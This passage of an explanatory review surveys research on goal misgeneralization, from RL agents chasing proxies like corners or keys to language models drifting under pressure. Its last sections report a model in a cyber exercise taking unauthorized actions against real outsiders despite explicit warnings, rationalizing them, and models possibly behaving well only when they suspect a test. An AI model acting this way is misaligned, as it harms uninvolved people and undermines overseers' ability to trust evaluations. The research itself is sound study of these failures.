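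When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents went for the moved coin far more often, and randomizing more levels helped further. An agent that always runs to the end usually misses the coin's 10 points in a randomized level, so training can correct that behavior.

In a second game, a mouse had to find cheese in a maze that was different every time. If the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, the mouse went to that corner in the test, wherever the cheese was. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, and enlarged the region step by step. The agents found cheese elsewhere in the maze more often as the region grew, but they still relied on the location until it was quite large. This doesn't fit well with a goal of only reaching the corner, because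 in a large region an agent that walked to the corner and stopped would usually miss the cheese. To score well in training, it also had to respond to the cheese, at least once it was near the corner.

In the third game, the agent collects keys and uses each one to open a chest, and only opening chests earns points. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although the delay lowered their score. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the game trying to reach the images of keys it already had, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. The agents' goal may therefore not be exactly "collect keys".

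Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent tends to learn a proxy goal when the proxy is easier to learn than the intended goal or is achieved more often. Keys meet the second condition because the agent picks one up before every chest it opens. The paper compares this to evolution, which selected humans for having descendants but produced humans who care more about food and love.

### Two proxies from one training process

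The training method in these experiments uses a policy, or actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and helps to train the policy. Langosco and colleagues recorded the critic's estimates for 950 images from CoinRun levels. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the agent could walk through the end wall, it always kept moving right, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall.

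So the critic had learned to value the wall and the policy had learned to go right, from the same rewards. A researcher looking inside the system for a stored goal might well have chosen the critic's estimates and predicted that the agent would stay at the wall. But the critic plays no part in choosing moves after training, so the policy's proxy is the one that matters for predicting this agent. The result is a warning for mechanistic definitions of a goal, because something inside a system can look like its goal without guiding what it does.

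### Partners, shields and trees

One of Shah and colleagues' examples is an agent that another team had built for a different purpose. The agent has to visit coloured spheres in a three-dimensional world, in an order that changes from game to game. It gains a point for each correct sphere and loses points for wrong ones. In training, the agent sometimes had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner and to remember the order after the partner left. When Shah and colleagues replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a bad order, the agent still followed it and scored far lower than an agent that moved at random.

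The agent could have noticed that its partner was wrong, because it observed its own past rewards. But the partner had never been wrong in training, so following it had always meant visiting the spheres in the right order. The original team had also trained the agent to predict its partner's position, which may have made following easier to learn. The team suggests training with a wider range of partners, so that the agent learns whom to follow.

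In another example, an agent in a grid gains a point for each apple it collects and loses one when a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, and when a monster hits an agent with a shield, both the monster and the shield disappear. The best strategy is to collect shields while there are monsters and apples once the monsters are gone. Shah and colleagues trained one agent on 25-step games and tested it on 200-step games. Trained agents have often destroyed all the monsters by the end of 25 steps, so the longer games contain a period without monsters that this agent had hardly ever seen. It kept collecting shields and got fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step games. An agent trained on 100-step games behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200-step games.

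Shah and colleagues describe a spectrum of goals compatible with the short training, from preferring shields only when there are monsters to always preferring them. A goal's place on this spectrum can be described by *w*, the number of apples a spare shield is worth to the agent when there are no monsters. The intended goal has *w* = 0. Games of 25 steps almost always have monsters, so training hardly affects *w*, and the agent could end up with almost any value of it. The agent in the experiment fell somewhere in the middle, since it collected some apples when there were no monsters, but too few. Whether it has the intended goal then depends on how many missed apples the definition allows.

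In the third example, the agent causes the shift by learning. It earns reward by chopping down trees, and new trees grow faster the more trees are left. It learns continuously in one environment that never resets, so its training distribution is everything it has experienced so far. At first it moves at random, rarely chops a tree and usually has ten around it. While it is clumsy, chopping better always increases its reward, so its experience is compatible with any goal from chopping sustainably to chopping as fast as possible. Then it becomes good enough to make trees scarce, which it has rarely experienced, and it chops down the last ones. In most runs the environment lost all its trees, and reward stayed near zero for a long time before the agent learned to leave small groups of trees alone. When Shah and colleagues set the growth rate of an empty environment to zero, the trees never came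 back.

The tree example shows that a shift can occur without an experimenter or outside event causing it. It is a less clear case of a wrong goal, because Shah and colleagues count only agents that could quickly learn the intended task, and this agent took a long time to learn to chop sustainably. The delay may only have occurred because an agent can learn little in an environment without trees. One could test this by putting the agent, at its peak, in an environment with a few trees and measuring how quickly it learns to spare them.

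### Two pulls in one network

Langosco and colleagues described the maze agent as heading for the corner instead of the cheese. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of that team's networks in more detail and found this description too simple. The network had been trained with the cheese somewhere in the 5-by-5 region at the top right. They sampled 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 that had the cheese outside that region and contained a "decision square", where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner split.

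The network reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these mazes, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. Mini and colleagues predicted the outcome in held-out mazes from three distances: from the cheese to the corner, from the decision square to the cheese along the path, and from the decision square to the cheese in a straight line. Their predictions were right 82.4 per cent of the time. The network thus pursued the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others, depending partly on the layout.

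A network with a single goal, which gave some value to the cheese, some to the corner and a small penalty to each step, would also choose differently in different mazes. But the straight-line distance to the cheese would not affect its choice, because it can't walk through walls. In the experiment, straight-line distance still predicted the choice after Mini and colleagues had controlled for the length of the path. They conclude that seeing the cheese nearby activates the pursuit of it. One could add this to the utility function by making cheese worth more when it is close by on the screen, and could go on adding terms until the function fitted every maze, but the function would then be close to a list of what the network does.

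Activity inside the network gives some support to the idea of separate pulls. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to the maze. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels that are active at the position of the cheese. When they replaced the numbers in these channels with those from a maze with cheese in a different place, the network's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes. When the other maze had its cheese in the same place, the move changed in 11 per cent. Setting a single number in one of these channels to a high value often sent the network to the matching part of the maze, as if there were cheese there. Moving the real cheese was more effective, so the network probably also tracks the cheese in ways Mini and colleagues did not find.

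The researchers also ran the network on a maze with and without cheese and took the difference between its internal states. Subtracting this difference from the internal states in other runs made the network much less likely to go for the cheese. Adding a similar difference for the corner made it more likely to go to the corner, and making both changes at once had both effects. But adding the cheese difference did nothing, and neither did subtracting the corner difference, so these edits could not adjust either tendency in both directions.

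This network is therefore poorly described as having one wrong goal. It reached the cheese more often than not in mazes unlike any from its training, and in a few mazes it went neither to the cheese nor to the corner. Under the definition, it pursues the cheese relative to a family of mazes in which the cheese is close by, but not relative to the family of all mazes. The same may be true of the CoinRun agents, which missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it.

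### Training against the proxy

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) precisely defined a distinguishing shift and used the definition to compare training methods. They considered an intended goal, a proxy goal and a set of levels, such as mazes with the cheese in various places.

1. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. Training on such a level can never count against an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly.
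2. A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible score on the intended goal.
3. A shift is proxy-distinguishing if a share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the later levels are C-distinguishing, and all the others are non-distinguishing.

Because of the word "some" in the second definition, a level counts as distinguishing when walls cut off the corner. Every policy is then equally good at reaching the corner, including one that avoids the cheese. But a mouse looking for the corner might still come across the cheese in such a level.

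The first of two theorems concerns the usual training method, which maximizes the average score over a fixed set of levels. Suppose that scores lie between 0 and 1 and that training stops at some policy within ε of the best average. If α is at most ε, training could stop at a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly after the shift and falls more than β × C short on the intended goal. For example, if 1 per cent of the training levels are distinguishing, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training could stop at this policy if ε is 0.02. If C is 0.5 and 90 per cent of later levels are distinguishing, the same mouse then falls more than 0.45 short. The theorem does not show that training is likely to end with this mouse.

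The second theorem concerns a method in which an adversary chooses the levels where the agent has the most regret, and training minimizes that regret. This objective is called minimax expected regret. If the mouse always went to the corner, the adversary would pick only distinguishing levels, and the mouse's regret would be more than 0.5. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the agent can see which level it is in, so one policy can be optimal in every level, and the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε in every level the adversary could choose, however the distribution shifts among those levels. It therefore meets the low-regret requirement in the definition of a goal, for the intended goal. When the agent can't see everything about the level, some regret is unavoidable and the guarantee is weaker.

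The experiments used three games on a 13-by-13 grid, modelled on those of Langosco and colleagues. The last column of the table gives the approximate share of distinguishing levels at which the usual training method avoided goal misgeneralization.

| Game | Levels where the goals agree | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | cheese in the top left corner | cheese anywhere | 10% |
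| Cheese on a dish | cheese and dish together | cheese and dish placed independently | 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

In CoinRun, 2 per cent of distinguishing levels had been enough to make a large difference, so there doesn't seem to be a general threshold. Longer training helped only a little. In the dish game, with one distinguishing level in a thousand, the usual method gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. With even fewer such levels, it did not match in 1,500 million steps what most of the adversarial methods achieved in 200 million.

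The adversarial methods train the agent on a store of levels where it has high regret. The simpler one, robust prioritized level replay, can only reuse levels that came up in the ordinary training mix. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels, such as adding a wall. In the main experiments, these edits could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one, but they could produce more distinguishing levels from those already stored.

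Both methods estimate regret using the best possible score on a level. For this score, Abdel Sadek and colleagues used either the highest score any version of the agent had achieved on the level or the true maximum, which they could calculate because the games were small. In the corner game, every adversarial method avoided goal misgeneralization when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing. ACCEL with the true maximum avoided it in all three games at every positive share they tested, down to one level in 100,000. But with the highest achieved score, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests. An agent seldom scores well by luck in a maze with only three chests, so its highest score there is low, its estimated regret is small, and the adversary passes over these distinguishing levels.

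When there were no distinguishing levels in training, the adversarial methods failed too, unless their edits could create some. ACCEL succeeded even then if its edits could move the cheese anywhere. So the method can find situations that designers would not have thought to include, but only if their level generator or editing rules can produce them. It also needs a reward that is correct in the unusual levels.

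In the dish game, Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave the agent six copies of the information about the dish and one about the cheese, to make the proxy goal, the dish, more attractive. With a single copy of each, all the training methods, including the ordinary one, were fairly resistant to goal misgeneralization. An agent's preference between two goals that training rewards equally can therefore depend on small details of how its input is arranged.

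Some agents learned the intended goal only in part. For each agent in the corner game, Abdel Sadek and colleagues took one maze and put the cheese on each of 122 squares in turn. Agents trained with better methods reached the cheese on more squares, but some agents had blind spots where they failed to reach it. A test with only a few cheese positions might have missed these.

An agent could also score low after a shift because it had lost an ability, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked for that in two ways. First, they tested the agents on non-distinguishing levels, where the agents still did well, apart from those in keys and chests that had never seen such levels. Second, they scored the agents on the proxy goal in the distinguishing levels, a score never used in training. In the corner and dish games, the agents that did badly at reaching the cheese did well at reaching the corner or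 the dish, which is good evidence that they could still find their way around a maze.

The check is weaker for keys and chests, where Abdel Sadek and colleagues found it hard to define the proxy and reported the average number of keys the agents were carrying. With ten keys and three chests in the maze, an agent that wandered and had trouble finding chests would also end up carrying many keys. Comparing the agents with one that moves at random would help rule this out.

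### Preferences among 24 objects

All of these experiments tested agents on one or two kinds of shift. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) tested each agent in 276 new environments. Brown and Young trained agents in small mazes to reach an object with a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents trained on one object each. Another 96 started as copies of these and then trained on a second object. Brown and Young then tested all 108 agents in mazes with two objects, using every pair from a set of 24. The set included a colour and two shapes that no agent had trained on. They ran each agent 100 times on each pair and recorded which object it reached first.

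Training had given the agents no reason to have consistent preferences among objects they had never had to choose between. To see whether they did, Brown and Young gave each object a score V for each agent, as in the Elo system for rating chess players:

P(agent chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((V_B − V_A)/400)).

If A scores 200 points more than B and B scores 200 more than C, the agent should choose A over B 76 per cent of the time and A over C 91 per cent of the time. No set of scores would fit an agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Brown and Young calculated the scores from three quarters of the data and used them to predict which object in each remaining pair the agent would choose more often. These predictions were right 89.7 per cent of the time, so most of these agents' choices fit a stable ranking.

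The rankings depended on the agents' whole training history. Agents tended to pursue objects that shared a feature with their training goal, and shape usually mattered more than colour, although colour mattered more in a similar test by Langosco and colleagues. Agents still valued features of the first goal after the second stage of training, even when the second goal lacked them. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more and the new feature less.

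Brown and Young explain these effects with a simple model. Each feature has a value, an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training on an object raises the values of its features until the total reaches a fixed level. Suppose this level is 4, all values start at 0 and all features are equally easy to learn. The table compares an agent that trains only on red rings with one that trains first on red crosses and then on red rings.

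| | Red ring only | Red cross, then red ring |
|---|---|---|
| Value of red | 2 | 3 |
| Value of ring | 2 | 1 |
| Value of cross | 0 | 2 |
| Total for a red ring | 4 | 4 |
| Total for a red cross | 2 | 5 |

Red was already worth 2 when the second agent started training on rings, so the values of red and ring each had to rise by only 1. Both agents reach red rings reliably, but the model predicts that the second agent will prefer a red cross to the red ring it has just trained on. A test with only a red ring in the maze would not detect this preference.

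In the full model, some features can be easier to learn than others, and training on one feature can affect the value of another. With 57 fitted numbers, it predicted the preferences of 298 agents better than the alternatives Brown and Young tried. Some of these agents had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the preferences of agents with two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so the order seems to explain only a small part of the differences between agents. All the agents used the same type of network and the same training algorithm, and Brown and Young trained each agent only once.

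### What the attributions can predict

The researchers assume something like the consistent-pursuit definition of a goal when they describe their results, so none of these experiments tests whether that definition is right. They say that the CoinRun agent has a goal because it goes competently to the same place in every new level. Someone who thinks a goal requires an inner representation could call the same behaviour a habit of moving right. The experiments can still show whether attributing a goal to an agent helps predict what it does next.

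The CoinRun experiment alone is weak evidence of this. Langosco and colleagues mostly named the agents' goals after seeing what the agents did in the changed levels, so the names were bound to fit. They acknowledge that other goals, such as heading for a tall wall, might explain the same behaviour. The level with the passable wall gave stronger evidence, because "go right" and "go to the wall" predicted different behaviour there and only "go right" matched what the agents did. Abdel Sadek and colleagues named their proxies before testing the agents, and Brown and Young predicted choices that they had not used to fit the scores, so the results could have shown their attributions to be wrong.

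Another way to avoid naming goals after the fact is to read them from the policy. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) does this for a small grid in which the target is always at the top right and a patch of lava never moves. The policy is a decision tree, a series of simple, readable conditions. If none of them refers to the target's position, the agent can't be following the target, and a researcher can see this before changing the grid. Most large networks can't be read this way.

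The experiments also provide little evidence of how often goal misgeneralization happens. Shah and colleagues point out that they designed many of their examples to show it. They would like researchers to vary the features that never change in training and count how many of these changes lead a system to pursue a different goal. Brown and Young's 276 pairs partly do this, but they vary only the colour and shape of objects in a maze.

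## Whether language models pursue the same goals across contexts

The agents in the maze and coin experiments each trained on a single game, but a language model takes on whatever task its prompt describes. A few worked examples in the prompt can take the place of training, and Shah and colleagues found an early case of goal misgeneralization from such examples. They prompted Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, with ten short dialogues. In each one, a user wants the value of an expression with exactly two unknowns, such as x + y − 3, and the computer asks for the unknown values one at a time and then answers.

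Shah and colleagues then gave Gopher expressions with zero to three unknowns. It handled those with one or three unknowns correctly. But when asked for the value of 6 + 2, Gopher asked "What's 6?" and answered 8 only after the user replied. The table shows how many questions Gopher would ask under three candidate goals.

| Unknowns in the expression | "Ask for each unknown, then answer" | "Ask two questions, then answer" | "Ask for each unknown, but always ask something" |
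|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The expressions with one and three unknowns rule out the goal of asking two questions. Only the expression with no unknowns distinguishes the other two goals, and Gopher's behaviour there fits the last column, the goal that Shah and colleagues attribute to it. The prompt had even told Gopher to give the value once it knew all the variables. But Gopher's behaviour could also be a habit of opening with a question. A researcher could test this as psychologists test rats, by making the question useless or counterproductive, for example with a user who never replies.

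Failures like this were once easy to attribute to poor generalization. In 2018 Shah remarked that AI systems generalized badly, which would have meant that his definition applied to few of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1 per cent. In November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard set-up. Models' abilities now often carry over to new situations, so lost ability explains fewer failures than it used to, and it matters more whether their goals carry over too.

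### A language model in a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, a Project Telos study, tested gpt-oss-20B on grid navigation. The model was given the whole grid as text, told to reach the goal square and asked for one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and from open rooms to mazes with only one route. The share of optimal moves fell from 97 per cent on the smallest grids to 79 per cent on the largest, and from 100 per cent in open rooms to 67 per cent in the mazes.

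Limited ability would produce the same decline, so the decline is weak evidence about the goal. The researchers therefore also changed the grids without changing their difficulty. They reflected each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, exchanged its rows and columns, or swapped the start and goal squares. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to any measure.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. A model biased towards moving right would do worse on a reflected grid if the goal had been on the right, and better if it had been on the left. If the original goals were spread evenly, these effects would cancel out, and a test for a consistent difference between the originals and their reflections would miss the bias. How much the results changed from grid to grid would be more informative.

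The study's other change was to add a key. In one version, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. A second version had no door, so the key had no use, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. About 97 per cent of all its moves were optimal, and three quarters of the rest went towards the key.

In a third version, two equally short routes led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key 67 per cent of the time. It reached the goal in 71 per cent of runs, compared with 76 per cent when the key was absent. With about a hundred runs of each kind, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

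The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained also collected useless keys, but in training they had always collected keys before getting a reward. Nobody had rewarded gpt-oss-20B for keys in this game. The researchers conjecture that it had learned from text that keys in games mean progress, and that the instruction in the prompt did not fully suppress this association. If so, a language model can bring a proxy goal to a task it was never trained on.

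### Maps and plans inside the model

A model that takes a wrong turn may be heading for the right place but have a mistaken representation of the grid. To test this, the researchers trained probes, small classifiers that predict some fact from a network's internal activity, to identify what each square of the grid contained. The best type of probe was right about 70 per cent of the time. Its predictions for the positions of the model and the goal were on average less than two squares off, even on the largest grids, but it was much worse at locating walls.

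The researchers then worked out the best moves on the decoded map. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the decoded map. This suggests that many of the model's mistakes came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

However, if the model went by the decoded map, its moves should fit that map at least as well as they fit the real grid. In most conditions they fitted it less well. In open rooms, all of the moves were optimal on the real grid, but 95 per cent were optimal on the decoded map. The researchers attribute this to their method of picking only the most likely square for the goal and for the model. When they allowed several candidate squares, the moves fitted the decoded maps better than they fitted the real grid. Part of that improvement is automatic, because each extra candidate makes more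 moves count as optimal.

They also tried to change the model's moves by replacing some of its internal activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the model was elsewhere. This worked only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once. Replacing it in a single layer, at the positions where the probes had read the map, had no effect. The probes can read the map there, but nobody has shown that the model uses that map to choose its moves. Similarly, in CoinRun, the critic's estimates looked like a goal but did not determine the moves.

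Other probes predicted the model's next move correctly 42 per cent of the time just before its written reasoning and 66 per cent after it. They were better at predicting five moves in a row before the reasoning, when they succeeded 7 per cent of the time. Random guessing would succeed about once in a thousand attempts, but it is a weak baseline because consecutive moves on a grid often repeat. The results suggest that the model starts with a rough plan, which reasoning narrows down to the next step.

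### How hard a model tries

Two systems can pursue the same goal with different amounts of effort. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* estimates each model's capability, then calculates how much of it the model uses. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs of each task for sets of three, four and five blocks. The models had to build the tallest two-block tower and divide the blocks into two towers of similar height. They also had to build those towers while random actions replaced 20 per cent of their own, and to do all of this without knowing the block heights beforehand.

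Most models scored below 1, the score for full use of their capability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to 1, but even they seemed to fall slightly short whenever they had to measure the blocks. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task.

In one log, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and got readings of 10.17 and 10.29 centimetres for two of them. It wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but went ahead without doing so. A single reading of a block that size has a typical error of about 1 centimetre, so a difference of 0.12 centimetres is almost no evidence of which is taller. Averaging ten readings would have cut the error to about 0.3 centimetres.

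The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, they also ranked in roughly that order on a separate test of what Nagel called persistence, in which a 15-block tower fell down partway and the model could rebuild it or give up. This is some evidence that effort is a trait a model carries from one task to another. But all the tasks involved blocks, and Everitt and colleagues say a convincing demonstration would need hundreds of tasks in many domains.

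Everitt and colleagues also changed the wording of the prompt. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter. Telling a model that its answer doesn't matter resembles a devaluation test, so a goal-directed system should try less in response. Even with the encouraging prompt, the model fell well short of what it could do. The models tested are now old, and the team couldn't test the reasoning models of the time systematically because these kept inventing replies from the environment.

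### Stated preferences and long tasks

Both of these studies gave models their goals in the prompt. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for goals that models already have. They described many pairs of outcomes, asked models to choose one from each pair, and fitted a utility function to the choices, much as Brown and Young scored coloured objects. Larger models made more coherent choices.

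Coherent answers to one kind of question may not carry over to others. A forced choice records a preference even when the model has none, and the answer might depend on which option comes first, on the wording, or on the role the prompt assigns. A stricter test would fit the utilities to choices made under one wording, then use them to predict choices under another wording and what the model does when it can act with tools.

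Research on "goal drift" examines a model's actions over a long task. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had language models manage a simulated share portfolio. The prompt gave each model a goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Emails and news articles then pushed it towards a competing goal, such as profit, without directly instructing it to change. The drift score measures the fall in the share of the budget invested in companies that fit the original goal, compared with a run without pressure. A model that puts 80 per cent into low-emission companies without pressure and 60 per cent under pressure scores 0.2.

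Four models from 2024 all drifted from their goals. When the goal was stated plainly, drift scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit. Adding that this was the model's "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift. So by the standard of consistent pursuit, whether these models had the goal depended on how emphatically it was stated. A model that ignores its goal with or without pressure also scores 0, so a score of 0 doesn't show that a model pursues its goal.

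In a harder version, the prompt told the model to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, and then to cut emissions. The models had to recognize when to switch, sell the shares they had bought and buy different ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought unsuitable shares after the switch in 240 runs, even when the profit phase had filled more than 90,000 tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word). GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of trading. The models failed to sell old shares more often than they bought new unsuitable ones.

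Arike and colleagues tested several explanations for the drift. When they replaced the profit phase with an equally long stretch of one repeated token, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the instruction was not the main cause. When they replaced the model's earlier replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of replies replaced. The models seem to have copied the pattern of their own past behaviour, as Gopher copied the dialogues in its prompt. An overtrained rat's pressing has a similar explanation, but the rat learns over days and the models within a single conversation. Arike and colleagues call this evidence suggestive because most correlations were not statistically significant.

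*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that recent agents, told to maximize a simulated fund's profits, kept to that goal under pressure. But when given the record of a weaker agent that had drifted from the goal, they often continued its behaviour instead of correcting it. This matters when one model takes over a task that another began.

It is unclear how much of the drift counts as abandoning a goal. The messages in the experiment came from the fund's stakeholders and employees, and they worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty. A human manager might also reconsider a policy when the fund's investors objected to it. The models may have consistently pursued a broader goal, such as serving the people they worked for, and treated the messages as evidence of what those people wanted. Testing them with messages from strangers who had no stake in the fund would help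 to show whether they were doing this or were just suggestible. Arike and colleagues advise against using their tests to compare later models, which need to be tested on longer and more complex tasks.

### Conditional goals

A model that raises profits for one user and cuts emissions for another may be pursuing the single goal of doing what its prompt asks. It is harder to identify the goal of a system that pursues X in one context and Y in another when nobody has asked it to switch. One can say that it has no goal across the two contexts, or that it has the conditional goal "X in the first context, Y in the second".

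The schema allows both answers, because the candidate goal X fails on a family of shifts that includes both contexts, while the conditional goal passes. But an observer can construct a conditional goal like this for any system, and with enough contexts the result is as uninformative as Shah's function that rewards whatever the policy prescribes.

A conditional goal is informative if its condition is simple and predicts the switch in contexts that the observer did not use to find it. Suppose a model pursues either profit or low emissions in each of ten contexts, which allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns. An observer tries to predict the goal from one of eight yes-or-no features of the context, such as whether the prompt mentions investors. Each feature could predict either goal, so the observer has at most 16 conditions to try. If the model chose between the two goals at random with equal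 probability, the chance that any of these conditions would fit all ten contexts is at most 16 in 1,024, or about 1.6 per cent. An observer who allowed arbitrary combinations of features could fit every pattern, so a perfect fit would not be evidence of a conditional goal.

Many conditional goals also come from a single goal combined with changing facts. In Shah and colleagues' game with monsters, an agent pursuing a high score has reason to collect shields first and apples later, even though this looks like two goals. The agent that kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone failed because its behaviour did not depend enough on the context.

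People often pursue different things in different contexts. A supermarket buyer may bargain over every penny at work and then leave a generous tip at dinner, and we still think the buyer has goals. One reason is that the buyer could explain the switch by whose money is at stake. Another is that some goals, such as staying out of prison, hold in both places. We also expect the buyer to weigh one concern against the other if the contexts conflict, for example if the restaurant's owner is also a supplier.

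The same questions apply to a language model. Does the switch follow from a feature that bears on the task, do any limits hold in every context, and what happens when two contexts overlap? The trading experiment tested overlapping contexts by setting an instruction against pressure from stakeholders, and small differences in wording changed the outcome. Framing and persuasion also affect people, so this is a difference of degree. But a person's limits usually hold when the topic changes, while recent evidence suggests that a model's limits may not hold when it goes from answering questions to carrying out a task.

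### Acting and answering

That evidence comes from an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. In July 2026, it gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left real internet access on, and the safeguards that normally limit the model's use for hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to compromise an uninvolved person's software project. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

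In its written reasoning, the model described this person as a simulated part of the exercise. If it sincerely believed that, it may have had the harmless goal of completing an exercise without hurting anyone and a false belief, like the drone with the mislabelled map. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation by replaying the run from just before the key moment. They added up to 16 clarifications to the summary the model was working from, stating that the person was real and unconnected with the exercise. A simulator supplied all the responses, so nothing reached the internet.

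These clarifications form a distinguishing shift. They should change the behaviour of a system whose goal is to finish the exercise without harming outsiders, but not that of a system whose goal is just to finish it. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer, more often than not, that continuing would be harmful and out of bounds when the researchers asked it directly, but its actions did not change. With all 16 clarifications, it continued in every one of 25 runs. When the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to go ahead, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

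Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning. They catalogued 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave about whether the person was real, all favouring the conclusion that the person was simulated, which would have made it acceptable to continue. They suggest that training may have favoured reasoning that reaches whatever conclusion lets the model finish its task, though they lack the information about training to confirm this. An old difficulty is that an observer can excuse almost any failure by attributing a suitable false belief, but here the observer can check the belief separately, and the model's answers contradict it.

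The gap between a model's answers and its actions depends on the question asked. In one comparison, six of the seven models often continued in circumstances where they answered that doing so would harm a real person. When the researchers asked only whether the person was real, the gap was clear in three. Self-reports agreed well with behaviour in the trading experiment, where models that had drifted also tended to describe their goals differently. A model's account of its goals can therefore be accurate in one setting and misleading in another.

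### Tests that a model recognizes

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated exercises with different details and gave them to eight models. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider, and the reason that appeared most often in its reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Went through with it | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
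| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | harmful or out of bounds |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 ever went through with it. Judging by their reasoning, though, GPT-5.5 might go ahead in an exercise without the obstacles, while Opus 5.5 would still have the same reason to stop. The rate for Opus 4.8 might be too low, because it ran out of space for text in 153 of its 200 runs.

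The newer Claude models seem to have improved a great deal, but they also recognized the exercises as tests much more often. In 2 per cent of its runs, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore do not attribute the improvement to better goals. A model might avoid harming outsiders in every context, or only when it suspects that someone is checking.

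A rough calculation shows how often a model would have to suspect a test for suspicion to explain the improvement. Suppose it takes the action in 60 per cent of runs when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. To match Opus 5's overall rate of 1 per cent, it would have to suspect a test in about 98 per cent of runs. If its reasoning mentioned the possibility in only half of them, the rate should be about 30 per cent, and a much lower rate would be evidence of a real change. Researchers could also examine only the runs that show no sign of suspicion, although a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

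Suspicion can also distort results in the other direction. A model that believes its surroundings are simulated, but not that anyone is testing its conduct, may do things it would not do to real people. GPT-6 Astra correctly concluded in 89 per cent of its runs that its tools' replies were fabricated. Its 32 per cent rate may therefore overstate what it would do outside a simulation, although its actions still broke the rules of the exercise.

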